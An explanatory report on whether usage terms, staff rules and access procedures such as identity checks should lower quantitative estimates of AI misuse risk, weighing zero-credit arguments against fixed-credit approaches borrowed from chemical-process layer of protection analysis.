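# Whether policy and access controls can be credited in risk estimates for AI misuse

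## How misuse risk is estimated and where rules and access procedures enter

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks, run frauds or work towards a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do once a model can help with such acts, and lawmakers have begun to put figures on the harm they want to prevent. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). To apply these thresholds, someone has to estimate how much harm a model is likely to add, and then how much of that harm the developer's precautions prevent.

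Some precautions are technical, such as filters on a model's output or training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Others are rules and procedures that people have to follow, which safety engineers call administrative controls. Analysts disagree about whether, and by how much, an administrative control should lower a risk estimate.

### Three kinds of rule, and what credit means

Usage terms are the rules a provider sets for its users, including the penalties for breaking them. For example, OpenAI has an addendum for customers who get special access to its models for cybersecurity work. If a customer breaks the addendum and harms a third party as a result, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Such a clause cannot physically stop anyone, so any effect it has comes from people wanting to avoid the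 penalty.

Staff rules bind a developer's own employees and contractors. One common rule limits who may access a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights could run or modify the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends "least privilege", under which people get only the access their job requires, but notes that someone with permission can still pass the weights to someone without it.

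An access procedure is the steps a provider follows to approve, refuse or remove a user. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they plan. OpenAI reviews each request, and approval is not automatic. Individuals also go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the kind of identity verification that banks carry out. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026 or return to the ordinary level of access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides such a review into a policy on which uses deserve access and a check of the user's identity and trustworthiness.

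Most real schemes combine administrative and technical controls. A passkey is a technical control, but deciding to require one and judging who should have one are administrative. For a risk estimate, the label for the whole scheme matters less than which of its parts depend on a person following the procedure.

Crediting a control means lowering the estimated risk by some amount and attributing that reduction to the control. The risk that remains is called residual risk. *Belief at Risk* (2026), a proposal for measuring the risk of AI agents, includes a simple example in which governance controls reduce risk to 0.2 times its original level, which is a credit of 80 percent. That number is illustrative, not measured. A rule can be sensible, inexpensive and legally required and still earn no credit if nobody can show that it lowers the expected harm.

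### The risk equation

One of the most explicit methods for making these estimates comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Its researchers take risk in the sense usual in safety engineering, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break this down into four factors:

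Risk per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that every step of an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The method estimates the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI can raise either one. It may draw in people who would never have tried before, or it may let existing criminals work faster. Access procedures mainly affect the number of actors, and only where somebody controls access. A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor usage and close accounts, whereas an open-weight release, which anyone can download, reaches every class of attacker at once, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

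The third factor is itself a product of probabilities. An intruder may need to get into a network, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and steal data. The analyst estimates the chance of each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before. If there are five steps and each has a 46 percent chance of success, the overall chance is about 2 percent. Halving the chance of any one step halves the risk, so a control on a necessary step is valuable wherever it is in the chain.

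The same control reduces risk less when the attacker has alternatives. Suppose an intruder can get in through a deceptive email or a software flaw, each with a 30 percent chance of success, and can try both. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 percent. A control that halves the email route's chance of success to 15 percent lowers the total only to 40.5 percent, a fall of about a fifth.

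The full method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack, that stand in for a larger share of the risk.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into its steps.
3. Estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, from incident data and case histories.
4. Pick measurable signs of AI capability, in practice benchmark scores, that bear on each factor.
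5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The difference from the baseline is the uplift, the risk that AI adds.
6. Combine all the estimates by simulation into a range of possible totals.

For the fifth step, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. The Monte Carlo simulation turns the answers into probability distributions, draws one value for every factor and calculates the resulting risk, repeating the draw and calculation many times. The output is a distribution of annual losses, which shows how unsure the experts were.

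*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated one scenario, ransomware against small companies. A language model playing five expert roles estimated the other eight, and one human expert reviewed the results. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. No single factor accounted for the rise across the scenarios, so no one factor in the equation is always the best target for a control.

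The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and part of their model is already out of date. The strongest system in their calculations solved 55 percent of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks used for the estimates. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because top scores had reached about 93 percent.

The experts on the panel differed far more about how AI changes quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about how it changes probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count has no such limit. Even so, crediting access procedures with keeping attackers out means reducing one of the least certain numbers in the model.

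### What a control can change

Suppose attackers with access to an AI model make 100 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, and each success costs its victims USD 50 million. On average, two attempts succeed each year, so the expected annual harm is USD 100 million.

| Effect of the control | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected annual harm | Credit |
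|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 2% | USD 50m | USD 100m | none |
| An identity check prevents a quarter of the attempts | 75 | 2% | USD 50m | USD 75m | USD 25m |
| Account closures cut attackers off midway | 100 | 1% | USD 50m | USD 50m | USD 50m |
| A staff rule speeds up warnings to victims | 100 | 2% | USD 40m | USD 80m | USD 20m |
| Refused applicants switch to an equally good model | 100 | 2% | USD 50m | USD 100m | none |

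In the last row, the identity check may run perfectly, refuse every suspicious applicant and keep good records, yet expected harm doesn't change. Less visibly, a check also earns no credit if it stops only attempts that had no chance of succeeding. Suppose it turns away 50 such attempts. Attempts fall by half, but the chance of success among those that remain doubles to 4 percent, so expected harm is still USD 100 million. An analyst who lowered the number of attempts but forgot to raise the chance of success would wrongly report a credit of USD 50 million.

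The second row also overstates the credit, because it is calculated as if attackers who lose access to the model give up. Suppose instead that without AI the same people would make 80 attempts a year with a 1 percent chance of success, for an expected harm of USD 40 million. The uplift is then USD 60 million, the most that any restriction on the model can prevent. If the check keeps out a quarter of the attackers and they go back to their old methods, it removes a quarter of the uplift. Expected harm falls to USD 85 million, and the credit is USD 15 million instead of USD 25 million.

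If a control that acts on the third factor makes attempts succeed less often, some attackers may stop trying, so the control could lower the first factor as well. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not track this link between the chance of success and the number of actors, so an analyst who follows it would miss that part of the control's benefit.

The published cyber estimates include no credit for any access procedures. They rest on the assumption that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed a closed model's safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. In their list of limitations, Murray and colleagues describe the missing multiplier for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. In the invented case, expected harm would be USD 40 million plus that probability times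 USD 60 million.

They left the multiplier out because even leading models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. That is a good reason to doubt refusal training but a weaker reason to ignore identity checks, since a person without an account can't use the model to try a jailbreak. Someone who is refused an account may still be able to borrow or steal one, or find a comparable model elsewhere.

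### A rule as a barrier, and a rule as support

A rule can enter the equation as a barrier or as support for another control. A barrier stands between the attacker and the harm and has its own factor. The identity check is a barrier because it stops some attempts, which reduces the number of actors. A supporting rule keeps another control working. For example, the developer's procedure for keeping a reviewer on duty stops no attacker by itself, but a monitor that flags suspicious conversations is useless if nobody reads the alerts.

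*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly separates access safeguards, which keep attackers away from the system entirely, from maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards effective over time. It also suggests turning a usage policy's prohibition on cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent them. The prohibition then defines what to prevent, and other measures prevent it. The prohibition might also deter a few users, which would make it a weak barrier. Usage terms and the bans that enforce them can therefore play both roles at once.

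An analyst who credits both roles can count the same reduction twice. In the USD 100 million case, suppose the monitor stops 60 percent of attempts while a reviewer is on duty, and the staffing procedure keeps one there 90 percent of the time. Together they stop 54 percent of attempts, and expected harm falls to USD 46 million. If the analyst took the 54 percent from the monitor's record in live operation and then credited the staffing procedure with a further 30 percent reduction because it is important, the estimate would drop to about USD 32 million. The extra reduction of about USD 14 million would be an error, because the live record already included the effect of having reviewers on duty.

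The mistake is easy to make because each half of the claim sounds true. Removing the monitor eliminates USD 54 million of protection, and removing the staffing procedure eliminates the same USD 54 million because nobody reads the alerts. Together, the two controls are also worth USD 54 million. If the developer had tested the monitor only in a laboratory, with a reviewer always present, the procedure would still belong in the calculation, but as a correction that lowers the monitor's credit from 60 percent to 54 percent.

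Risk modellers have rules against this kind of double counting. Murray and colleagues leave out any step that would fail in the same way as an earlier step. In some of the cyber scenarios, they set the attacker's chance of evading defences at 100 percent because the estimates for other steps already took evasion into account. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which deals with AI agents, instead uses a fraction, with factors that make an attack more likely or worse in the numerator and factors that make it harder or speed up recovery in the denominator. This keeps a control from being counted in both places. It does not prevent double counting between the monitor and its reviewers, which both belong in the denominator, so the analyst still has to check what the measured figure already includes.

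### What capability thresholds leave out

Most developers do not yet calculate in this way. Their frameworks typically require a certain set of mitigations, which may include access restrictions, once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. SaferAI argues in its cyber study that nobody in this arrangement measures the risk itself, so "we cannot know by how much the mitigations reduce risk" or whether they are enough. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A developer whose model crosses a threshold can add an identity check and comply fully with its own framework without anyone having estimated how much of the added harm the check removes.

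The objection is sound, and it applies to technical safeguards as much as to rules. An equation does not answer it. Murray and colleagues propose that developers calculate how strong mitigations must be to keep risk below a limit, measure how strong they are, and compare the two. The equation is enough for the first step, but the second needs data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. Anterola and colleagues, who use much the same equation, present the reductions they calculate as targets for an auditor to check, not as evidence that any existing access scheme achieves them. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to look for structured ways to turn safeguard tests into residual-risk estimates, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations*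 (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

An analyst who has to decide now how much credit to give rules and access procedures can take one of three positions. The strictest is to give no credit and estimate misuse risk as if they did not exist, because the people who do the most harm are the most likely to break or evade them. The second is to give a limited, preset credit to a rule that meets fixed conditions, such as those process-safety engineers use to decide whether a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer, able to stop an accident by itself. The third is to give credit equal to the measured effect, even if that is zero, and to express it either as an exposure factor, which compares harm under different terms of release, or through an uplift model.

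Their disagreement is partly factual. They differ over whether access checks keep out capable attackers or mostly incapable ones, whether usage terms and bans deter people who intend harm, and whether staff keep following a rule after the first few months. The rest of the disagreement is about the burden of proof: how much evidence must support a number before it can be used to lower a risk estimate, whether expert surveys can replace data, and whether anyone outside the company can check the result.

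## The case for giving no credit

The strictest position is that rules and procedures should get no credit in a risk estimate. An analyst who holds it may still want the developer to have usage terms, identity checks and staff rules, but estimates the risk as if none of them existed. The arguments for this position come from product safety, the protection of nuclear sites and recent work on AI risk, though most of the people who make them don't conclude that the credit should be zero.

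### Why an analyst might insist on zero

Usage terms depend on the user's cooperation. Someone preparing a biological attack already risks life in prison, so the threat of losing an account adds almost no deterrent. A provider may find that 99 percent of its users follow the terms, but almost none of those users planned to cause mass harm, and everyone who did may be in the other 1 percent.

With open weights, even the threat of enforcement disappears, because the developer cannot withdraw access (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026) or trace a particular misuse back to its source (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on draft US guidance, Schuett, Williams and colleagues point out that a developer also cannot keep an open model from particular people, such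 as terrorists.

Attackers also choose where to attack. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, a presentation from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, contrasts this with ordinary safety analysis. How often a pump breaks does not depend on the other safeguards, so an engineer can estimate that rate and multiply it by the chance that the safeguards fail. An attacker first weighs the chance of success and the likely damage, and may give up or pick an easier target. A fixed probability of attack captures neither response. Wyss quotes Norman Rasmussen, a founder of probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power, who said in 1976 that he did not believe its procedures could quantify security risks.

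An average refusal rate is a poor guide to the value of an access check because attackers can look for the weakest reseller. Suppose a developer sells access through ten resellers. Nine refuse 95 percent of malicious applicants and the tenth refuses 20 percent, so the average is 87.5 percent. If attackers pick a reseller at random, one in eight gets access. If they all find the tenth, four in five do. In that case, an analyst who credited the average would cut the estimated number of attackers by seven-eighths, when the correct cut is one-fifth.

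Attackers may also get around one model's access controls by using another model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A strict identity check on the closed model would have made very little difference to an attacker who needed only that kind of help.

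However, Wyss argues against putting a probability of attack into any long-term estimate, whether the safeguards are rules or machines. Wyss would instead rank attacks by difficulty, which a rule can increase, for example by forcing the attacker to recruit two insiders instead of one. Wyss accepts that attack probabilities are useful in the short term, when intelligence about a specific threat supports them.

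Giving credit for these controls can also create false precision. In older industries, engineers know from long experience how often a given control fails. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the evidence on whether controls for advanced AI work is severely limited, and warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty. A guessed 50 percent credit looks the same in a spreadsheet as a measured one. Anterola and colleagues put numbers on different terms of release, but say that their cyber model's sources are weakest on this point. Schuett and colleagues concluded in 2024 that risk estimates were still too unreliable for deciding whether to deploy a model, and preferred thresholds based on capabilities, which developers can test more reliably.

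Wrongly crediting a control also does more harm than wrongly giving it no credit. Suppose that releasing a model behind an identity check would bring a net benefit of USD 100 million if the check works and a net loss of USD 1 billion if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the check works, release has a positive expected value only when 100*p* is greater than 1,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed about 91 percent. An analyst who is 80 percent sure that the check works should still advise against release. For catastrophic harms, the ratio of loss to benefit is higher, so the required confidence is close to certainty.

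Fixing the credit at zero also prevents developers from negotiating it. The developer proposes the number, and a large credit may allow it to release its model sooner or more widely. Outside review only partly helps. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many assessments described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor and set the scope.

### The safety-engineering ranking

Sceptics can also appeal to a long-standing principle of product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, comes from the two main international standards bodies and tells the writers of safety standards in what order to reduce risk:

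1. Inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces the risk by changing the product itself.
2. Guards and protective devices.
3. Information for users, such as instructions and warnings.

On a machine with a blade, a design that keeps the blade out of reach takes priority over a guard, and a guard takes priority over a warning label. Design features are likely to keep working, but guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may ignore information. ISO/IEC Guide 51 therefore forbids using information as a substitute for safe design or guards. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide's 2014 edition after a review in July 2025.

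Usage terms seem to be a form of information for users, and attackers are the users least likely to follow it. Guide 51 was not written with attackers in mind. It defines foreseeable misuse as the product of readily predictable human behaviour, such as that of children or elderly people. If well-meaning users often ignore instructions, there is even less reason to rely on instructions to stop hostile users.

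But the ranking only gives an order of priority. It doesn't measure how much each control reduces risk, so a control ranked last can still reduce it. Guide 51 lists information, training and supervision among its risk reduction measures. Some administrative controls also belong higher in the ranking. An identity check can turn away someone who refuses to cooperate, so it works more like a guard than a warning label. Staff rules apply in a workplace, and according to a note in Guide 51, workplaces can often control risk better than homes can, through training, protective procedures and equipment that workers have to use.

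The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, gave no credit to the lowest-ranked type of control, stating that "manufacturers shall not attribute additional risk reduction to the information given to the users". The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), by a working group of device certifiers and industry associations, read this less strictly. It allowed credit for instructions telling a user how to avoid a hazard if the manufacturer documents their effect, but not for a list of the risks that remain. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in this looser reading, and the European Commission had not accepted the paper.

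The distinction is still reasonable. *Risk mitigation through information*, from the Johner Institute, a firm that advises device makers, gives the example of an instruction to unplug a device before opening it. Following the instruction protects a technician from a shock, but merely reading that some risk of shock remains does not. Manufacturers have to prove that the instruction works, usually with usability tests.

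The same test would do little to justify giving credit to usage terms. The technician wants to avoid the shock and so will usually comply once the instruction is clear, but an attacker can understand a ban on cyberattacks and still carry out an attack. As with medical devices, credit for AI controls should require evidence of an effect, and for usage terms that means evidence about people who intend harm.

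Ziosi and colleagues apply the Guide 51 ranking to AI directly. They order safety measures by where they act:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data | Filtering dangerous material out of the training data |
| Model | Training the model to refuse, or to lose harmful knowledge |
| System | Monitors and filters around the model |
| Ecosystem | Documentation and incident reports |

The paper likens data filtering to inherently safe design, but its ranking has no separate level for access controls and usage policies. It mentions restricting access as one possible response to a monitor's alarm, and it covers gated release and internal use policies in a separate discussion of deployment decisions. It also leaves security out of its scope. A sceptic therefore can't cite the paper as ranking access checks last.

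The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the ranking predicts effectiveness for AI. Filtering the training data seems able to keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but not to remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. At the model level, a single public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of commercial models. A measure's rank is a reason to try it early, but somebody still has to measure its effect.

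The European Union's AI Act doesn't help with access procedures either. Account checks and bans operate while a system is in use. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) compares the draft law's measures with the three steps and observes that the measures cover the design phase but not the phase of use.

### Testing a model before its safeguards

Developers often assess what a model can do before accounting for safeguards. Such an assessment measures capability rather than the risk of misuse, though it resembles giving safeguards no credit and people sometimes treat it as a precedent for doing so.

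Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a two-stage assessment. The developer first gives the model tasks that stand in for steps towards severe harm. If the model fails them, this is evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. If it succeeds, the developer has to add mitigations, have a red team try to defeat them, and argue from the results that the risk is now low enough. The developer therefore uses the capability test to decide whether the model needs safeguards, and considers how well they work only in the second stage.

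Safety engineers call the risk before mitigations inherent risk and the risk that remains after them residual risk. In the earlier invented case, an identity check lowered expected harm from USD 100 million to USD 85 million. The inherent risk is USD 100 million, but an analyst who gives the check zero credit reports that figure as the residual risk too, and so claims that the check did nothing.

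In some scenarios, access controls do deserve no credit. Thieves who steal a model's weights bypass the identity check, so an estimate of the harm from theft should give the check no credit. The developer also can't shut down what others build with a leaked model, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. But the credit is zero because of the path the attacker takes, so it would be wrong to assume the same for a scenario in which the attacker applies for an account.

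### How well the position stands up to its critics

Giving a check no credit means estimating that it stops zero percent of attackers, which is as precise as any other estimate. If nobody has measured the check, the evidence may support only a range, such as zero to 60 percent. Zero is the low end of that range, so it is defensible as a worst case, but as a best estimate it has no more evidence behind it than 30 percent does.

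Analysts of nuclear security have made a version of this objection. *Frequency of Attack and the Safeguards and Security Risk Evaluation Process* assumes that attacks on US nuclear sites are rare because the sites are well protected, not because nobody wants to attack them. Its example is the World Trade Center bombing, whose perpetrators chose a target without armed guards or barriers. If this assumption is right, an estimate that ignored deterrence would predict far more attacks than occur. The assumption is hard to test, because attacks would also be rare if few people wanted to carry them out. Armed guards are also a poor analogy for a clause in a customer agreement.

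Underestimating misuse risk does more harm than overestimating it, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before release but doesn't make zero an accurate estimate of the credit. The decision-maker can demand that evidence by applying a safety margin. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for a margin that allows for people getting around mitigations, although Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out. If the analyst sets the credit to zero out of caution and the regulator then adds a margin for the same uncertainty, the caution counts twice. If the regulator applies no margin, a deliberately low credit may be the only caution there is, but the analyst should state that it was set low on purpose.

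A more damaging problem is that zero credit treats a model that only a few hundred employees can use as if anybody could use it. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm under each release condition by multiplying the AI-enabled harm under public access by an exposure factor. They call release conditions "constitutive rather than incidental", because the same model might be unacceptable with public access and acceptable with staff-only access. An analyst who gives access procedures no credit has to set the factor for staff-only access to one, the same as for public access. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* advises developers to begin with closed or structured access and to release weights only after a long enough period without substantial harm. That advice makes little sense unless limits on access reduce the risk, or at least keep it reversible.

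As with the passkeys, people decide who can get through the login system, though a sceptic could reply that the system itself is a technical control and keeps the public out.

A stronger sceptical argument is that restrictions may not reduce exposure enough. On the central assumptions of Anterola and colleagues, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added cyber harm below USD 1 billion a year. They stress that this percentage is illustrative. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attackers admitted, a scheme that let in one attacker in fifty (2 percent) would miss the target. Checking whether a real scheme meets it would require data on wrongly approved applicants, hijacked accounts and people who buy access through others. It is therefore reasonable to think that staff-only use is much safer than public access and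 still doubt any specific estimate of how much vetting customers reduces risk.

Zero credit also weakens the incentive to improve access controls. Suppose a developer spends heavily to cut the share of malicious applicants it approves from 20 percent to 1 percent. Under a zero-credit rule, its estimated risk would not fall, and it would get no more credit than a competitor that never checks anyone. Regulators could require good checks separately. A developer that gets no credit for policy and access controls also has more reason to invest in technical safeguards, which is an advantage where a safer design is available. But if no design can distinguish a legitimate security researcher from a criminal who asks the same question, a zero-credit rule gives the developer no reward for finding out who is asking.

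The last difficulty is that giving procedures no credit is inconsistent with crediting technical controls, which need procedures too. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a Sandia presentation on nuclear security, defines a protection system as a combination of people, procedures and equipment. An AI monitor also depends on the staff who read its alerts. An analyst who gives those reviewers no credit has to give the monitor none for the harm that only a reviewer could prevent. Procedures can also be measured. Technical guidelines prepared for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed using inspectors' data to measure how well a site's protection works against different levels of adversary, and counted the contribution of procedures as well as equipment.

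### Where zero remains the right number

The case for giving no credit mostly holds for usage terms. Zero is a sensible default for the terms themselves in a catastrophic scenario with a determined attacker, and any other value is hard to justify if the model's weights are open. The case is weaker for petty fraud and casual abuse, where offenders may have more to lose than to gain and field evidence on deterrence could support a small credit. Closing an account is different because it can stop someone whom the terms did not deter.

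Giving access procedures zero credit is wrong as a general rule. A check can block someone who has no intention of obeying it, and an estimate that ignores this treats staff-only use the same as public access. The argument about weak points still holds in a narrower form. The credit should reflect the easiest route a capable attacker could find, including other companies' models, and should be zero if that route offers the same help. Even a high average refusal rate is not enough to show that the easiest route offers less.

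The case for giving no credit is weakest for staff rules, because they bind a small number of people whom the developer knows and can train, supervise and remove from access. Some companies nevertheless give human safeguards in chemical plants no credit, and a rule that relies on a single employee's goodwill deserves none when that employee is the attacker. But a rule that requires a second person's approval can stop a malicious insider, as long as the second person is honest and checks the request.

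## The case for limited credit under fixed conditions

Chemical plants and nuclear sites also depend on people following procedures. Many of their engineers credit a procedure with a small, fixed reduction in estimated risk if it meets a list of conditions. An analyst could treat AI access procedures the same way, giving the standard credit only to those that meet the conditions, so a developer could not negotiate a larger one.

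### Layer of protection analysis

The chemical industry's best-known version of this approach is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). *LOPA*, a short explanation from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes it as a simplified technique that uses order-of-magnitude estimates. It distinguishes a safeguard that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in a hundred, but not from one that fails one time in twelve. The first LOPA textbook came out in 2001, and engineers have probably carried out several million analyses since, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026).

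An analysis goes as follows:

1. Choose one cause and one consequence, such as a faulty level controller that makes a tank overflow.
2. Estimate how often the cause occurs. This is the frequency of the initiating event.
3. List the safeguards that could each stop the accident without help from the others. Give each one a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed.
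4. Multiply the frequency by all of these probabilities.
5. Compare the result with the frequency the company is willing to tolerate, and add safeguards if it is too high.

Accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

Suppose the level controller fails once every ten years. An automatic valve should then shut off the flow, but it fails one time in 100. A separate alarm also prompts an operator to close the feed by hand, which the operator fails to do one time in ten. The company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years.

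| | Controller failures per year | Automatic valve fails | Operator fails | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator credited | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 (one in 10,000 years) |
| Operator not credited | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) |

The tank just meets the target if the company counts the operator. Otherwise, it has to reduce the risk by another factor of ten, perhaps by fitting a second automatic shut-off.

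Some companies choose not to credit human actions in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, Bridges and Clark (2011) attribute this partly to the difficulty of estimating and measuring human error. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) respond that instruments fail too, and that a person can recognise a false alarm that would make an automatic system shut down the plant unnecessarily. All three work for a process-safety consultancy, and Bridges and Dowell helped create LOPA, so they are not neutral. But refusing all credit isn't always practical. *Use of Procedural Based Controls in Layer of Protection Analysis* (2008) points out that procedures are often the only control available during start-ups, shutdowns and batch production, even though the standard LOPA handbook gives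 them little credit.

### What a human layer has to satisfy

Bridges and Clark set the same conditions for people as for equipment. A layer has to be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, capable of stopping the accident, and kept in working order. The site also has to prove that the layer is as reliable as the analyst assumes, document all of this and audit it periodically.

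Independence is the hardest condition for people to meet. If an operator's mistake starts the accident, the analyst can't credit the same operator with correcting it, because whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness, a distraction or a faulty instruction, may still be present. Bridges and Clark extend this rule to the operator's whole workgroup, including supervisors, because colleagues quickly come to trust each other. Another group counts only if it shares no staff with the first and has an incentive to find and report mistakes, and audits and near-miss reports show that it does so. Bridges and Clark allow exceptions, for instance when enough time separates the mistake from the correction or when the alarm keeps repeating.

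Shared equipment can also break independence. If the alarm in the tank example took its reading from the faulty level controller, it would not sound, and the estimate would go back to one overflow in 1,000 years.

To be capable of responding, an operator needs enough strength to turn the valve and enough time to reach it. The time limit runs from when the reading crosses the alarm point to when no action can prevent the accident. In that time, the operator has to notice the problem, diagnose it and finish the response. Bridges and colleagues call for more than 10 minutes for work done in the plant and more than 5 minutes for work done entirely from the control room.

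A human layer that meets the conditions usually gets a failure probability of 0.1. Bridges and Clark estimate that an operator working under the best conditions would fail about 5 percent of the time, which analysts round up to 10 percent. Basic LOPA normally allows no value below 0.1, but a more detailed study can sometimes support 0.01 when the operator has over 40 minutes to respond.

According to both papers, a written procedure and a training programme are not enough to justify a failure probability of 0.1, though some organisations assume they are. In the 2026 version, an analyst may assume 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, can act without other people, and can see whether the action worked. Otherwise, the site has to calculate the failure probability or test it.

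### Drills, records and error rates

The site first writes a troubleshooting guide for each alarm. It then trains every operator who might have to respond, including those who cover for illness and holidays, and tests whether they can do so in time.

Three chemical companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, tried a simple test of how operators respond to alarms. A supervisor, usually with little warning, handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. No operator failed in 98 drills covering 12 kinds of alarm. Average response times ranged from 2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

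The operators still got a failure probability of 0.1. The drills did not test whether they would notice the alarm, and real emergencies are more stressful. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for stress, but the rate here was zero, so doubling it changes nothing. Only the cap prevented an absurdly large credit, which the data could not have supported with between 5 and 12 drills per alarm.

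Drilling every operator on every response takes time. In an example from Bridges and Clark, 20 operators must each know 130 responses, which requires 2,600 drills a year, or about 22 hours per operator. If the responses are similar enough to form one group, the site can run a random sample of 131 drills instead. The claimed failure probability of 0.1 is then invalid for the whole group if eight operators fail, or four after the adjustment for stress. The site records each drill so that an auditor can check the claim.

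A site can also estimate the failure probability using human reliability analysis. The analyst starts with a basic error rate for a type of task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as tiredness, time pressure and poor instructions. A handbook written for nuclear power plants, which Bridges and Clark cite, gives a one in 1,000 chance that someone ticking off a checklist of up to ten items will miss any given item. That figure assumes good conditions, which few if any chemical plants have. Poor control of a single factor can multiply the error rate by 3 to 50.

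The 2026 paper includes a formula of this kind. An operator who practises a response once a year has a baseline failure probability of about 0.022. High stress doubles it, and the slight tiredness that is normal in the industry doubles it again to 0.088, which is just low enough for the standard credit. If the response also requires several people to coordinate and the site has no rules for how they communicate, the probability rises to at least 0.26 and the layer earns no credit.

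### Warnings about overclaimed credit

The conditions only help if analysts apply them. *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (Lay, Long and two colleagues, 2012) describes what can happen when they don't. All four were officials at OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, but were giving their own views rather than agency policy.

They complain that hazard-review teams commonly list "operating procedures" and "training" as safeguards. Normal procedures keep a plant within its normal range, so they can't also count as protection once it leaves that range. Emergency procedures can count, provided that they are accurate and up to date and that trained operators can carry them out.

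Most of their examples are safeguards that existed on paper. One refinery took credit for a valve that an operator could reach only by climbing three 15-foot ladders and walking across a hot pipe. At another site, a reactor's main cooling failed and its emergency cooling turned out to be disconnected. An explosion minutes later killed four workers. At a chlorine facility, operators tested the emergency valves every day by pressing a button but never checked that the valves closed. Corrosion had jammed them, and when a hose failed, a large amount of chlorine escaped.

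These failures were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often a credited safeguard fails, but they show that a daily test can be worthless if it measures the wrong thing. Audits can be just as worthless. One employer's annual audit had confirmed inspections for only about 1 percent of its equipment.

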